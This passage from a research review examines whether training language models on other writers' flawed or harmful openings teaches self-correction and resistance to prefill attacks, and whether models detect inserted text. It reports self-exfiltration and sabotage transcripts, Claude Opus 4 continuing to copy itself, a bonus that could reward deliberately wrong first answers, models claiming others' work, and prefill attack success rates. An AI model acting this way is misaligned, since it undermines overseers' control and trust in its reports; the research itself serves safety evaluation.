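Shen and colleagues conclude that openings, even wrong ones, help by giving the model unfamiliar text to continue. They found that Qwen's predictions were more uncertain after Gemma's text than after Qwen's own, and that groups of attempts were less likely to be all correct or all incorrect.

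However, the differences in accuracy are small. Using Gemma's openings 50% of the time instead of 20% reduced accuracy with 128 attempts from 70.7% to 67.9%, and using them every time gave 68.5%. Changing this one training setting mattered about as much as changing the source of the openings. Gemma's openings were also better than Llama's and helped more, so quality may still matter somewhat among unfamiliar openings.

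The spread of rewards could explain many of these results without decisions playing any role. But the paired-problem experiment suggests that content also matters, because adding a related problem helped greatly while adding an unrelated one did not help.

Reward spread also doesn't fully explain why training with safe openings did worse than training without openings, because it implies only that the model learns little from requests with safe openings. The model may have learned to rely on whatever opening it was given. But it was also less safe on direct requests, which have no opening, so its lack of practice at reasoning on its own probably contributed.

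A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with correct openings and the other with flawed ones, and then compare the answers they write unaided. Each opening would be cut at the point from which the model succeeds half the time. Both copies would also need the same number of training attempts without openings, so that neither got more practice at starting an answer. None of these studies ran such a test.

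There is also no safety experiment in which every training response begins with someone else's words. Peng and colleagues came closest. They used an unsafe opening in the response to every harmful request, and results on jailbreak prompts still improved, but the model began its own responses to harmless requests.

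## Does practice on other writers' mistakes help a model correct its own?

If all the flawed openings in a training set contain arithmetic errors, such as 7 × 8 = 54, a model that multiplies well but often misreads the question would learn to fix errors it doesn't make. This mismatch matters little for resisting prefill attacks, because the model doesn't write the attacker's opening either, but it matters more for correcting the model's own mistakes.

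Training can also raise how often a model tries to correct its mistakes without raising how often those tries succeed, or the reverse. If a model tries to correct a share *a* of its mistakes and a share *s* of those tries succeed, it corrects a share *a* · *s* of its mistakes. A model that writes "wait, that's wrong" three times as often gains nothing if all the extra tries fail. It may do worse, because it can also change right answers to wrong ones.

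### Two attempts at a problem

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024). In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, they gave Gemini models two attempts at each problem. Between attempts, they told the model that there might be an error, whether or not there was one. The first attempt is a complete response rather than an opening, but it also gives the model possibly flawed text to improve on.

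They first tried supervised fine-tuning on data from the model's own earlier answers. STaR kept cases where the model had successfully corrected itself, while Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. The table shows results for these methods and their own, SCoRe, with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 math problems.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
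|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Some of the fine-tuned models learned not to change their answers. When its training data included pairs of right answers, the Pair-SFT model never changed a wrong answer to a right one, or a right one to a wrong one, on its second attempt. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse."

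The other problem was that the mistakes in the data didn't match the model's current mistakes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting stored first attempts, which it had written before training began, but much worse at correcting its new ones. So even when the data contains a model's own mistakes, they can stop matching the ones it makes as training changes it.

Coding tests gave a similar result. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. The two tests use different problems, and the repair problems are closer to the training data, so the difference may not be entirely due to who wrote the code.

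### How SCoRe rewards a correction

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) has the model write both attempts during training, so it practices on its own mistakes. This alone doesn't ensure that it learns to correct them, because it can earn the same reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. In one test, ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts but didn't widen the gap between them.

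The first stage therefore rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep first attempts close to those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by improving its second attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, two right answers earn 2, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1. In principle, the model could increase its total reward by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. There was no sign of this in mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

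Kumar and colleagues report that before SCoRe training, the model's second attempts scored 11.2 percentage points lower than its first, and that after training they scored 4.4 points higher. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. The trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix, but it fixed 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% before training. In coding, fixing wrong answers accounted for more of the improvement, as the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

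Removing either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the 4.4-point gain, a difference of about ten answers on 500 problems. In some runs, Kumar and colleagues also used stored first attempts from the original model as starting points for reinforcement learning, and found that this could help substantially when data was limited. Old mistakes can thus still be useful if the model writes its own corrections and is rewarded based on their quality.

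### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave a mistake in its own response uncorrected even when it has the knowledge to correct it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's response. In one example, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when it was in its own response.

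Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% when it is in its own response, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't write out their reasoning first. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training, so these models could often find the right answer but didn't begin correcting the error unless prompted.

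Training data probably explains the blind spot. In several ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median response contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of these reasoning examples, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, while the tests were mostly mathematical, so other models' corrections on other subjects were enough to teach the model to check its own work.

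Models that reason before answering had little or no blind spot, so the large blind spot is mainly a weakness of models, or modes, without such reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 11.7% of planted errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, and turning reasoning on instead raised it to 84.3%.

All of these errors came from outside the model. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Many of the rest may be beyond the models' ability, and prompting them to check more often would not help with those. The fine-tuning result concerns planted errors, so we can't infer from it how many of its own mistakes the trained Llama would fix.

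### Mistakes in pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on school-style math problems that a program generates. Each step of a solution calculates one quantity. Before some of the correct steps, the program inserted the name of a quantity that could not yet be calculated, followed by a marker for going back. Skipping ahead like this is also the most common mistake that models trained on error-free solutions make.

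Models learned more from solutions with mistakes than from the same amount of text with perfect solutions, even though they saw fewer problems. On one set of problems longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when a program inserted a mistake before each step of the training solutions with a 50% probability.

Loss masking made little difference to accuracy. With mistakes at that rate, average accuracy over all the tests was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it. The models also didn't usually copy the mistakes. At a rate of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. At 50%, they went back two to four times, and masking reduced that number.

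The reason is that the models mostly wrote the most likely next step. If two correct steps equally share half the probability and eight wrong ones equally share the other half, each correct step gets 25% and each wrong one 6.25%. A model that always picks the likeliest step will then avoid the mistakes, but one that samples in proportion to the probabilities will make them as often as the training text does. Chat models often sample with some randomness, and a harmful passage can do damage even if a correction follows, so the result is not a good reason to leave harmful openings unmasked.

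Teaching a model to correct its mistakes was harder after pretraining. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on solutions with mistakes. Its score on the longer problems went from 78% to between 59% and 78%, depending on the settings. But training all the weights on a large amount of this data worked.

Tsui succeeded with similarly light fine-tuning, but Llama's response to "Wait" shows that it could already correct itself to a large extent, whereas Ye and colleagues' models had never seen a correction. Light fine-tuning may be enough to bring out an existing ability but not to create one.

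Ye and colleagues also tried artificial mistakes that are easier to produce because they don't require checking whether a step is really wrong. The table shows the best average accuracy for each kind.

| Inserted mistakes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Any unused quantity from the problem | 93.5% |
| A quantity from later in the solution | 95.5% |
| A quantity that cannot yet be calculated | 97.7% |

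Inserted mistakes that name a later quantity too early resemble these models' usual mistake of skipping ahead. Drawing the mistakes from the whole problem adds quantities that the solution never needs, which these models rarely calculate anyway. A model can therefore learn a good deal from mistakes generated by a program, and apparently learns more when they resemble its own.

### More restarts, no better success

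McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, measured how often a model tried to correct itself and how often it succeeded. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a network's activations while it writes, to push answers toward an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability and drifted into discussing standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question. The model restarted in this way in 7.4% of steered responses, and about half of the restarts improved the answer.

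Smaller models rarely restarted, so the researchers tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B to do it. For the training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses that went off topic, admitted it and then answered properly. One began an explanation of fractions by describing Roman aqueducts. The loss excluded the off-topic part. As the share of these examples rose from 10% to 90%, the model restarted more often (*a* rose), but the share of restarts that improved the answer (*s*) stayed flat.

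The borrowed mistakes may still have taught the model something about correction, because the steering stayed on after each restart and could also spoil the second attempt. To measure this, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings from the steered 70B model and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted after 7.0 to 13.5% of the openings, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2 to 3% of comparable responses, and about half of those restarts helped. Reading the off-topic text was sometimes enough to trigger a restart, but continued steering made a good correction less likely. The researchers did not try training the small model with steering on.

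Another experiment tested whether recent on-topic text keeps a steered model on track. Continuations scored 8.7 on average with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening from an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. The corrections may have worked better as context than ordinary on-topic text, but the comparison used episodes in which correction had already improved the answer, which may favor the corrections.

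### Agents that start from a failed attempt

Software agents act in steps, so a mistake can leave behind broken files as well as misleading text. The text alone does some harm. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) restarted agents from the same point in a task and added either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns of the same length. The failed actions reduced success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral turns did.

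Several training methods use artificial failures. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) inserts a wrong tool call before a correct step, then adds a remark that the call failed. The mistake doesn't change the correct action, so the model doesn't have to repair any damage. *PALADIN* (2025) adds an extra loss on the steps that correct a tool failure.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, object that hand-made errors may not match the ones agents make. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt tasks in a Linux terminal and saved the full state of the machine after each failure. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over with the history of the failed attempt and the altered files. They told it that the attempt had failed, but not which tests it had failed, and described the attempt as its own. Lauffer and colleagues similarly rewrite the student's history in the stronger model's format before the handover.

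After removing failed or poor recoveries, Xie and colleagues had about 10,000 examples. They used 6,000 for supervised fine-tuning, with the loss only on the stronger model's text. The mistakes in these examples came from the original Qwen, so they become outdated as training changes the model, which is the problem Kumar and colleagues found. Li and colleagues address it in their DAgger-style training by collecting new labels as the student changes.

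Xie and colleagues instead add reinforcement learning from the agent's current failures. In each update, the agent makes 16 attempts at each of eight ordinary tasks and 16 attempts to recover from each of two failed ones. Recovery attempts start from the machine state and history left by the failure, and an automatic check of the finished task determines the reward. New failures go to the front of a queue, and the oldest drop out when it is full.

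| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Supervised recovery examples | 25.8% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| With reinforcement learning from current failures | 34.8% |

The benchmark starts each task from a clean machine, so the results show that practice on failed attempts also helped the agent with tasks it began itself. The improvement of 6.8 points over ordinary reinforcement learning is good evidence that practice on current failures helps. The gain from the supervised stage is harder to interpret, because there was no comparison with fine-tuning on the stronger model's complete, successful runs. The final agent recovered from more errors of every type, but its recovery rate was at most 32% for four of the five types.

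Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve correction too. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test with 191 histories that contained a failed tool call, about half from a trained agent and half from its untrained version. Given the same histories, the trained agent corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, and the untrained one 27.2%. These figures combine each agent's own mistakes with the other's.

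### Learning from six agents' failures

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, largely on other agents' failures. They collected failures from six agents that operate desktop programs, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B itself. It wrote 78.4% of the recoveries in the training data, with hints about what had gone wrong, and a stronger model wrote the rest. The researchers then deleted the hints, so the trained agent had to find each mistake itself.

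Before training, Qwen recovered from 0.35% of its failed states, and further training on clean demonstrations left that figure unchanged. Training on recoveries raised it to 10.33%. Success on tasks started from scratch rose from 9.2% to 24.5% after training on recoveries, and to 13.8% after training on clean demonstrations. The agent trained on recoveries also recovered from 14.9% of the failures of Kimi-K3, a stronger agent, which had itself recovered from 12.0% of them.

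This is fairly strong evidence that mixed sources can work. However, the failures in the recovery test came from Qwen before training, and the trained agent could be making different mistakes. The higher success on new tasks suggests that the training still helped, but some of that gain could come from avoiding mistakes instead of repairing them.

The same study shows that finding a mistake may not help much. In tasks that crossed several programs, untrained agents went back to the program where the mistake began in 33% of cases, and in 93% when a hint gave its location. Either way, only about one in ten of those that went back completed the task. Training didn't help with old mistakes either. The agents could see only the last 20 screenshots, and when the trained agent took control 20 or more steps after the mistake, it never recovered.

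Fixing only some errors may not help much. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs with errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Agents probably leave more errors uncorrected on harder tasks, so the difference isn't entirely due to recovery.

### When a model needs its own mistakes

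Practice on other writers' mistakes is often enough when the right response doesn't depend on exactly what went wrong. A refusal can follow almost any harmful opening, and RECAP's protection carried over between openings from different models. Such practice may also be enough when the model can already correct an error but rarely does, as with Tsui's planted errors. When a mistake needs a specific correction, artificial examples should at least imitate the kinds of mistake the model makes.

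A model's own recent mistakes matter more when it has to find and repair a particular fault, especially late in training, when its remaining errors may no longer resemble the stored ones. It therefore makes sense that Xie and colleagues train first on stored failures and a stronger model's repairs, then on the model's current failures with a reward for finishing the task. That reward favors successful repairs, whereas imitation can teach a model to write that it is correcting a mistake without correcting it well.

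The evidence for this division is still indirect, because most of the comparisons change the training method along with the source of the mistakes. Kumar and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and Xie and colleagues compared practice on current failures with no recovery practice, not with practice on another agent's failures. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model with the same reward on equally difficult mistakes, one on those it makes during training and the other on a different model's. After training, the test would separately count how often each copy tries to correct its own mistakes and how often it succeeds.

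## Can models tell that an opening is not theirs, and does training sharpen this?

A model that refuses after another model's harmful text may be responding to the harm, to the unfamiliar writing, or to both. More tests with other models' text can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a model that responds only to unfamiliar writing would not correct a harmful answer it had started itself.

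Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or edited. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured it in eight models that accept prefills.

### Detection and resistance

A model may object to a harmful opening without noticing that someone else wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore used harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. They asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which it made the same choice every time. Claude Opus 4.5 chose consistently on 652 of 1,527 questions.

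They then inserted reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier answer followed by the user's request for a final choice. In the main tests, the model being studied had written this text itself after being told to argue for a particular option. The results below are for text that argued against the model's usual choice.

Resistance is the share of cases in which the model ends up not taking the position in the inserted text. To measure detection, the researchers asked afterward whether any of the model's earlier text had come from someone else, and required an immediate answer. They scored detection by balanced accuracy:

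½ · (share of inserted text detected + share of its own text recognized)

On inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%, where guessing would score 50%. It never labeled its own text as someone else's, so it detected about 35% of the insertions (2 × 67.6 − 100). Its resistance was 48.6%.

Opus did better when it could reason before answering or when the question explained how prefilling works, and worse when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning. The 35% is therefore a lower bound on what Opus can distinguish.

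The next table combines the two measures for Opus. The first and last columns are calculated from the other published figures and may be off by a point.

| Inserted text | Detected and resisted | Detected only | Resisted only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 24% | 11% | 25% | 40% |
| Start of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Complete earlier answer | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

When the inserted text was the start of an answer, Opus went along with four-fifths of the openings that it later identified as foreign. This may be partly because Opus was asked about authorship only after it had written its continuation. Across all models and conditions, detecting an inserted opening and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08).

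Detection and resistance diverge because they depend on different features of the text. Wang and colleagues reported the effects as odds ratios, which multiply the odds of an outcome. For example, if a model resists 2% of the time, an odds ratio of 32 raises that to about 40%. For Opus, text that argued against its usual choice had an odds ratio of 32 for resistance but only 1.7 for detection. Rephrasing by another model had an odds ratio of 4.7 for detection and almost no effect on resistance. Two other Claude models also responded strongly to style, but Gemini 3 Flash did not.

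A model can thus return to its usual answer because of a firm preference, regardless of who wrote the opening. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on 331 questions about power-seeking and basic morality. Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell to 52.7%, close to guessing. When it objected openly, it criticized the question or called the earlier text its own mistake, and almost never attributed the text to someone else.

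### Style, success and stray tags

A model that detects few insertions can still be sensitive to style. Gemma 3 27B detected 1.0% of insertions rewritten in capital letters and 33.3% of those in pirate dialect, but 95.7% of those in a cutesy internet style full of stutters and misspellings. Qwen3-coder detected only 4.4% of insertions in the internet style.

High detection rates can also be misleading. The researchers couldn't insert text into closed models' hidden reasoning, so they put the inserted reasoning between visible tags in the response. When Opus explained why it thought someone had inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned unusual structure, mostly these tags. These explanations may not reveal what caused the verdict, but a test of hidden reasoning would not include the tags.

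Longer transcripts provide more clues of this sort. Wang and colleagues showed models full attempts to fix software bugs, some by the model itself and some by other models. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written and said it remembered "the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly every attempt, including most of its own successful ones.

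The testing software introduced another clue by adding hidden tags when it reloaded some of GPT-5.2's messages. The tags didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags shifted Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points on ordinary chats and by about 8 points in the other direction on software tasks, although the software figure comes from only 47 transcripts.

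The results also changed with the setting. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80.0% on software tasks and 52.3% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% and 74.0%. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), an earlier post by some of the same researchers, had already described the ability as inconsistent and shallow.

A more controlled experiment gave 14 models the same conversations and replaced some of the assistant's messages with text from other sources. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it rates a random replacement as more suspicious than a random original message 80% of the time. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked that a message wasn't theirs, and they rarely did.

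### What this means for prefilled tests

Evaluators use prefills to put a model in situations it rarely reaches by itself. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts of misconduct by AI agents, such as copying their own weights or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off partway and had models continue as if the models had taken the earlier steps. GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct about 94% of the time.

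This could mean that GPT-5.2 returns to good behavior after going wrong, or that it recognized the earlier steps as someone else's. When asked directly, Opus 4.5 denied producing 88% of the transcripts. The researchers could not measure false alarms because they had no comparable misconduct that Opus had produced on its own.

A misaligned model could pass such a test consistently only if it objected to inserted misconduct every time and never objected to its own. The detection rates above show that models are too unreliable for that. But partial recognition could raise a model's score, and an evaluator would not know by how much.

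A model can also accept the opening as its own and carry on. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic found in 2025 that once Claude Opus 4 believed it had started trying to copy itself elsewhere, it would generally continue. Anthropic described this as excessive deference to an earlier instance of the model. A test would miss this problem if the model disowned the first steps.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track prefill awareness and report detection and resistance separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists a section on self-recognition bias but none on prefill awareness. Its earlier card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions a minor regression in susceptibility to prefills compared with Sonnet 4.6. Susceptibility is closer to resistance than to detection, so neither evaluation replaces the measurements Wang and colleagues recommend.

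### Lower uncertainty on a model's own text

Another sign of recognition is the greater confidence of chat models when they continue their own text. G. and Lindsey measured it with entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain of the next token:

H = − Σᵥ P(v) · log P(v)

If "I" has a probability of 0.9 and "Step" has 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69 nats.

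Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the result can't be explained by one model's writing being easier to predict. It held when all five answered as a pirate. The difference in entropy was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

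Public checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, show when the effect appears in training. The base model showed almost none. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn, or without a chat template, its entropy was higher on its own text. DPO extended the effect to all three formats, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks then widened the entropy gap.

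Ordinary post-training already sharpens this implicit recognition. The sharpening begins with methods that use off-policy text, which surprised G. and Lindsey. They suggest that training on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident in those turns, and that this confidence then reinforces itself.

The reinforcement could work through surprise. A token's surprise, *S*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and found that the entropy of the next prediction, *H′*, approximately followed

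(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

A token that is more surprising than expected raises the model's entropy, its uncertainty about what comes next. The slope of this relationship, *a*, was similar in base and chat models. The constant β, the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected, was near zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in chats. Changing the network's internal representation of surprise also changed its entropy, so the link appears to be causal.

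This is a weak form of recognition, because an opening full of unlikely words would make a model less certain even if nothing in the network represented who wrote it. For the same reason, a difference in entropy doesn't show that a model will behave differently after text it didn't write.

### Why explicit reports use another mechanism

A model that reports a prefill might rely on the same surprise signal. G. and Lindsey tested this on Llama-3.1-70B by asking it to think of a food and prefilling the answer with "Haggis is". Chat models usually settle on a topic before they write the first word, so the opening probably conflicted with the food the model would have chosen. The model then had to report whether its answer had been prefilled, and across five subjects of this kind it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that it had.

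As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored results for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The opening now matched the apparent plan, and the reported probability of a prefill fell below 0.01 in four of the five subjects and to 0.16 in the other. In the reverse experiment, they gave the model a false plan after it had freely chosen a topic. This produced a false report in all eight subjects they tried, for at least one point of intervention.

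The replacement worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model must therefore compare its plan with its answer when it reports, whereas surprise affects its predictions while it is still writing. G. and Lindsey also split the replacement's effect into two parts. The part in the network's representation of surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect.

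A model could therefore get better at one kind of recognition but not the other. Training may change how a model reacts to text it didn't write, even if its answers about authorship stay the same.

### Disowning harmful answers

When the opening is harmful, a model's answer about authorship may mostly reflect its evaluation of the content. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 1,085 harmful requests, they prefilled a compliant opening, let the model finish the response, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

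Where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said that they had meant the prefilled answer 25.3% of the time on average. Nguyen and colleagues measure recognition by a gap:

gap = P(model claims the answer, no prefill) − P(model claims the answer, prefill)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 points. It claimed 12.7% of its prefilled answers as its own and about 87% of its ordinary ones. But this comparison is between refusals and harmful answers, so a model that disowned anything harmful would also have a large gap.

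Qwen seems to do roughly that. With harmless openings unrelated to the request, its gap was within 1 point of zero. Two Gemma models had at least as large a gap with harmless openings as with harmful ones, so they must have reacted to something else, possibly the irrelevance of the opening. The models also gave different reasons. Llama cited a policy violation in about half of its rejections, and Gemma cited a failure of its safety protocols in about half of its own, while Qwen mostly said that it hadn't intended the answer.

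Nguyen and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from six models, and the gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all of them. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in the four smaller models, and in Qwen3-14B it did so by about as much as removing the refusal direction, so not all of the effect is specific to refusal.

The results were very different when the models were asked whether anyone had tampered with their response. Three of the Qwen models said no almost every time, with or without a prefill. A developer who used only that question would conclude that these models did not notice the prefills.

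### Training models to disown prefills

Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine of the models to answer the first question correctly, by saying that ordinary answers were their own and prefilled ones were not. They tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, and tested the trained models on harmful requests kept out of training.

All three methods widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, mainly because the models more often labeled their ordinary answers as their own. The improvement didn't extend to the question about tampering, where Llama-3.1-8B's gap shrank from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, depending on the method.

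The training also made most of the models easier to attack. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of prefill attacks on Gemma-3-27B by 28.6 percentage points. Only Llama-3.1-8B appeared to become safer under all three methods, but when a larger model was used as the judge, attack success rose for every combination of model and method except one, where it fell slightly.

Training can make a model better at disowning a harmful answer and also more likely to write one. This happened even though the loss covered only the answer to the follow-up question, not the harmful response before it. Nguyen and colleagues think the reason is that the model uses the same weights to process an opening when reporting on it and to produce the continuation.

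### The worry about learned detection

Training a model on openings it didn't write could create the reverse problem, making it safer when it continues those openings but not when it continues its own. It would then do well in prefilled tests and badly when it started a harmful answer by itself. This could happen without the model intending it or being able to report it.

A model may learn to recover from harmful text only when the text looks like someone else's, and the training data often can't prevent this. If every harmful opening comes from another source, that narrow rule fits the data as well as the general rule of recovering from any harmful text. RECAP has an additional weakness because its supplied openings always argue for the wrong response. A model could earn full reward on those examples by doing the opposite of whatever the supplied text recommends.

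A small calculation shows how far a test could mislead. Let *d* be the probability that a model treats an opening as foreign, *g* its recovery rate when it does, and *r* its recovery rate when it doesn't. The overall recovery rate is

d · g + (1 − d) · r

As an invented example, suppose a model recovers from 99% of the openings it treats as foreign (*g* = 0.99) and 20% of the rest (*r* = 0.2). If it treats 90% of other models' openings as foreign, it recovers from about 91% of them. If it treats only 1% of its own openings as foreign, it recovers from about 21% of them. The harm would also depend on how often the model started a harmful answer.

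Related research shows that a model's learned behavior can depend on a cue. In inoculation prompting, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, developers add a request for an undesired behavior to the training prompts. The model then shows less of that behavior when the request is absent. An opening's foreign style could act as a similar cue without developers intending it.

Training with supplied openings also improved responses without them, both on jailbreak prompts and in mathematics, which counts against the strongest version of the worry. Opus's answers to the moral questions, where it resisted arguments without detecting that they were not its own, are further evidence that a model can reject an argument without treating it as someone else's.

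However, the safer responses to jailbreak prompts in those results may come from better starts, so they are little evidence of what a model would do after a bad one. Most of the safety experiments also used fairly small models, whereas the entropy difference that G. and Lindsey found grows with model size. Transfer may have been easier to obtain in models that are poor at telling their own text from other text, so it could be weaker in larger models, although no experiment has compared them.

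### Openings that the model wrote itself

The most direct remedy is to train on openings the model wrote itself. A language model's predictions depend only on the tokens it is given, so it can't tell an opening it has just written from an identical one that someone later puts after the same request.

This holds only if the request and any other context are also the same. "Haggis is" came from Llama's own answer to a request to describe haggis, yet after the broader request it led to higher entropy and reports of a prefill. Likewise, if a developer obtains a harmful opening by jailbreaking the model and then removes the jailbreak prompt, the opening is in the model's own style, but the model might not write it after the plain request. Openings also go out of date as training changes the model. Self-ReSET reduces this problem by collecting new ones.

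A well-trained model may write too few harmful openings for this to be practical. Another option is to make foreign text look more like the model's. Wang and colleagues had the model write the inserted text in imitation of five of its own ordinary answers. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of an answer, and from 9% to 0% for an earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less. The test question allows no reasoning, so stronger prompting might have led the models to detect more of the text.

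Developers could also mix correct and flawed openings from the same outside source, so that foreign style no longer predicts whether the model should continue the opening or correct it. Too many correct openings would leave the model little to learn, as Peng and colleagues found with safe openings. A small share might break the association, but nobody has tested what share is needed.

### A before-and-after test

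No published experiment appears to have measured prefill awareness before and after training on recovery examples or counter-aligned prefills. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, but they trained models to report prefills, not to recover from them.

A direct test could start with three copies of a model. One would train on ordinary responses, one on foreign harmful openings, and one on harmful openings of its own. All three would get the same requests, rewards and amount of training. Before and after training, researchers would collect harmful openings that each copy writes in response to plain requests. They would have another model rephrase each opening without changing its content or length, which gives pairs that differ mainly in style.

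Each copy would continue from both versions. If *R* is the share of openings from which it recovers, the quantity of interest is

D = (R_foreign − R_own) after training − (R_foreign − R_own) before training

Suppose recovery rises from 10% to 95% after foreign openings and from 15% to 60% after the model's own. *D* is then 35 − (−5), or 40 points. The training would still have helped a good deal with the model's own openings, but a test with foreign ones would greatly overstate that benefit. The copy trained on ordinary responses would show how much of *D* comes from further training in general.

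Researchers could use the same pairs to measure detection, with harmless text from the model as a control, and to measure the difference in entropy. If *D* grew while detection stayed the same, the model would have learned to treat foreign text differently without being able to report it. The main difficulty is sampling. A model that starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would need about 200,000 attempts to produce 200 openings, and the researchers would have to repeat the collection after training, when such openings are likely to be rarer.
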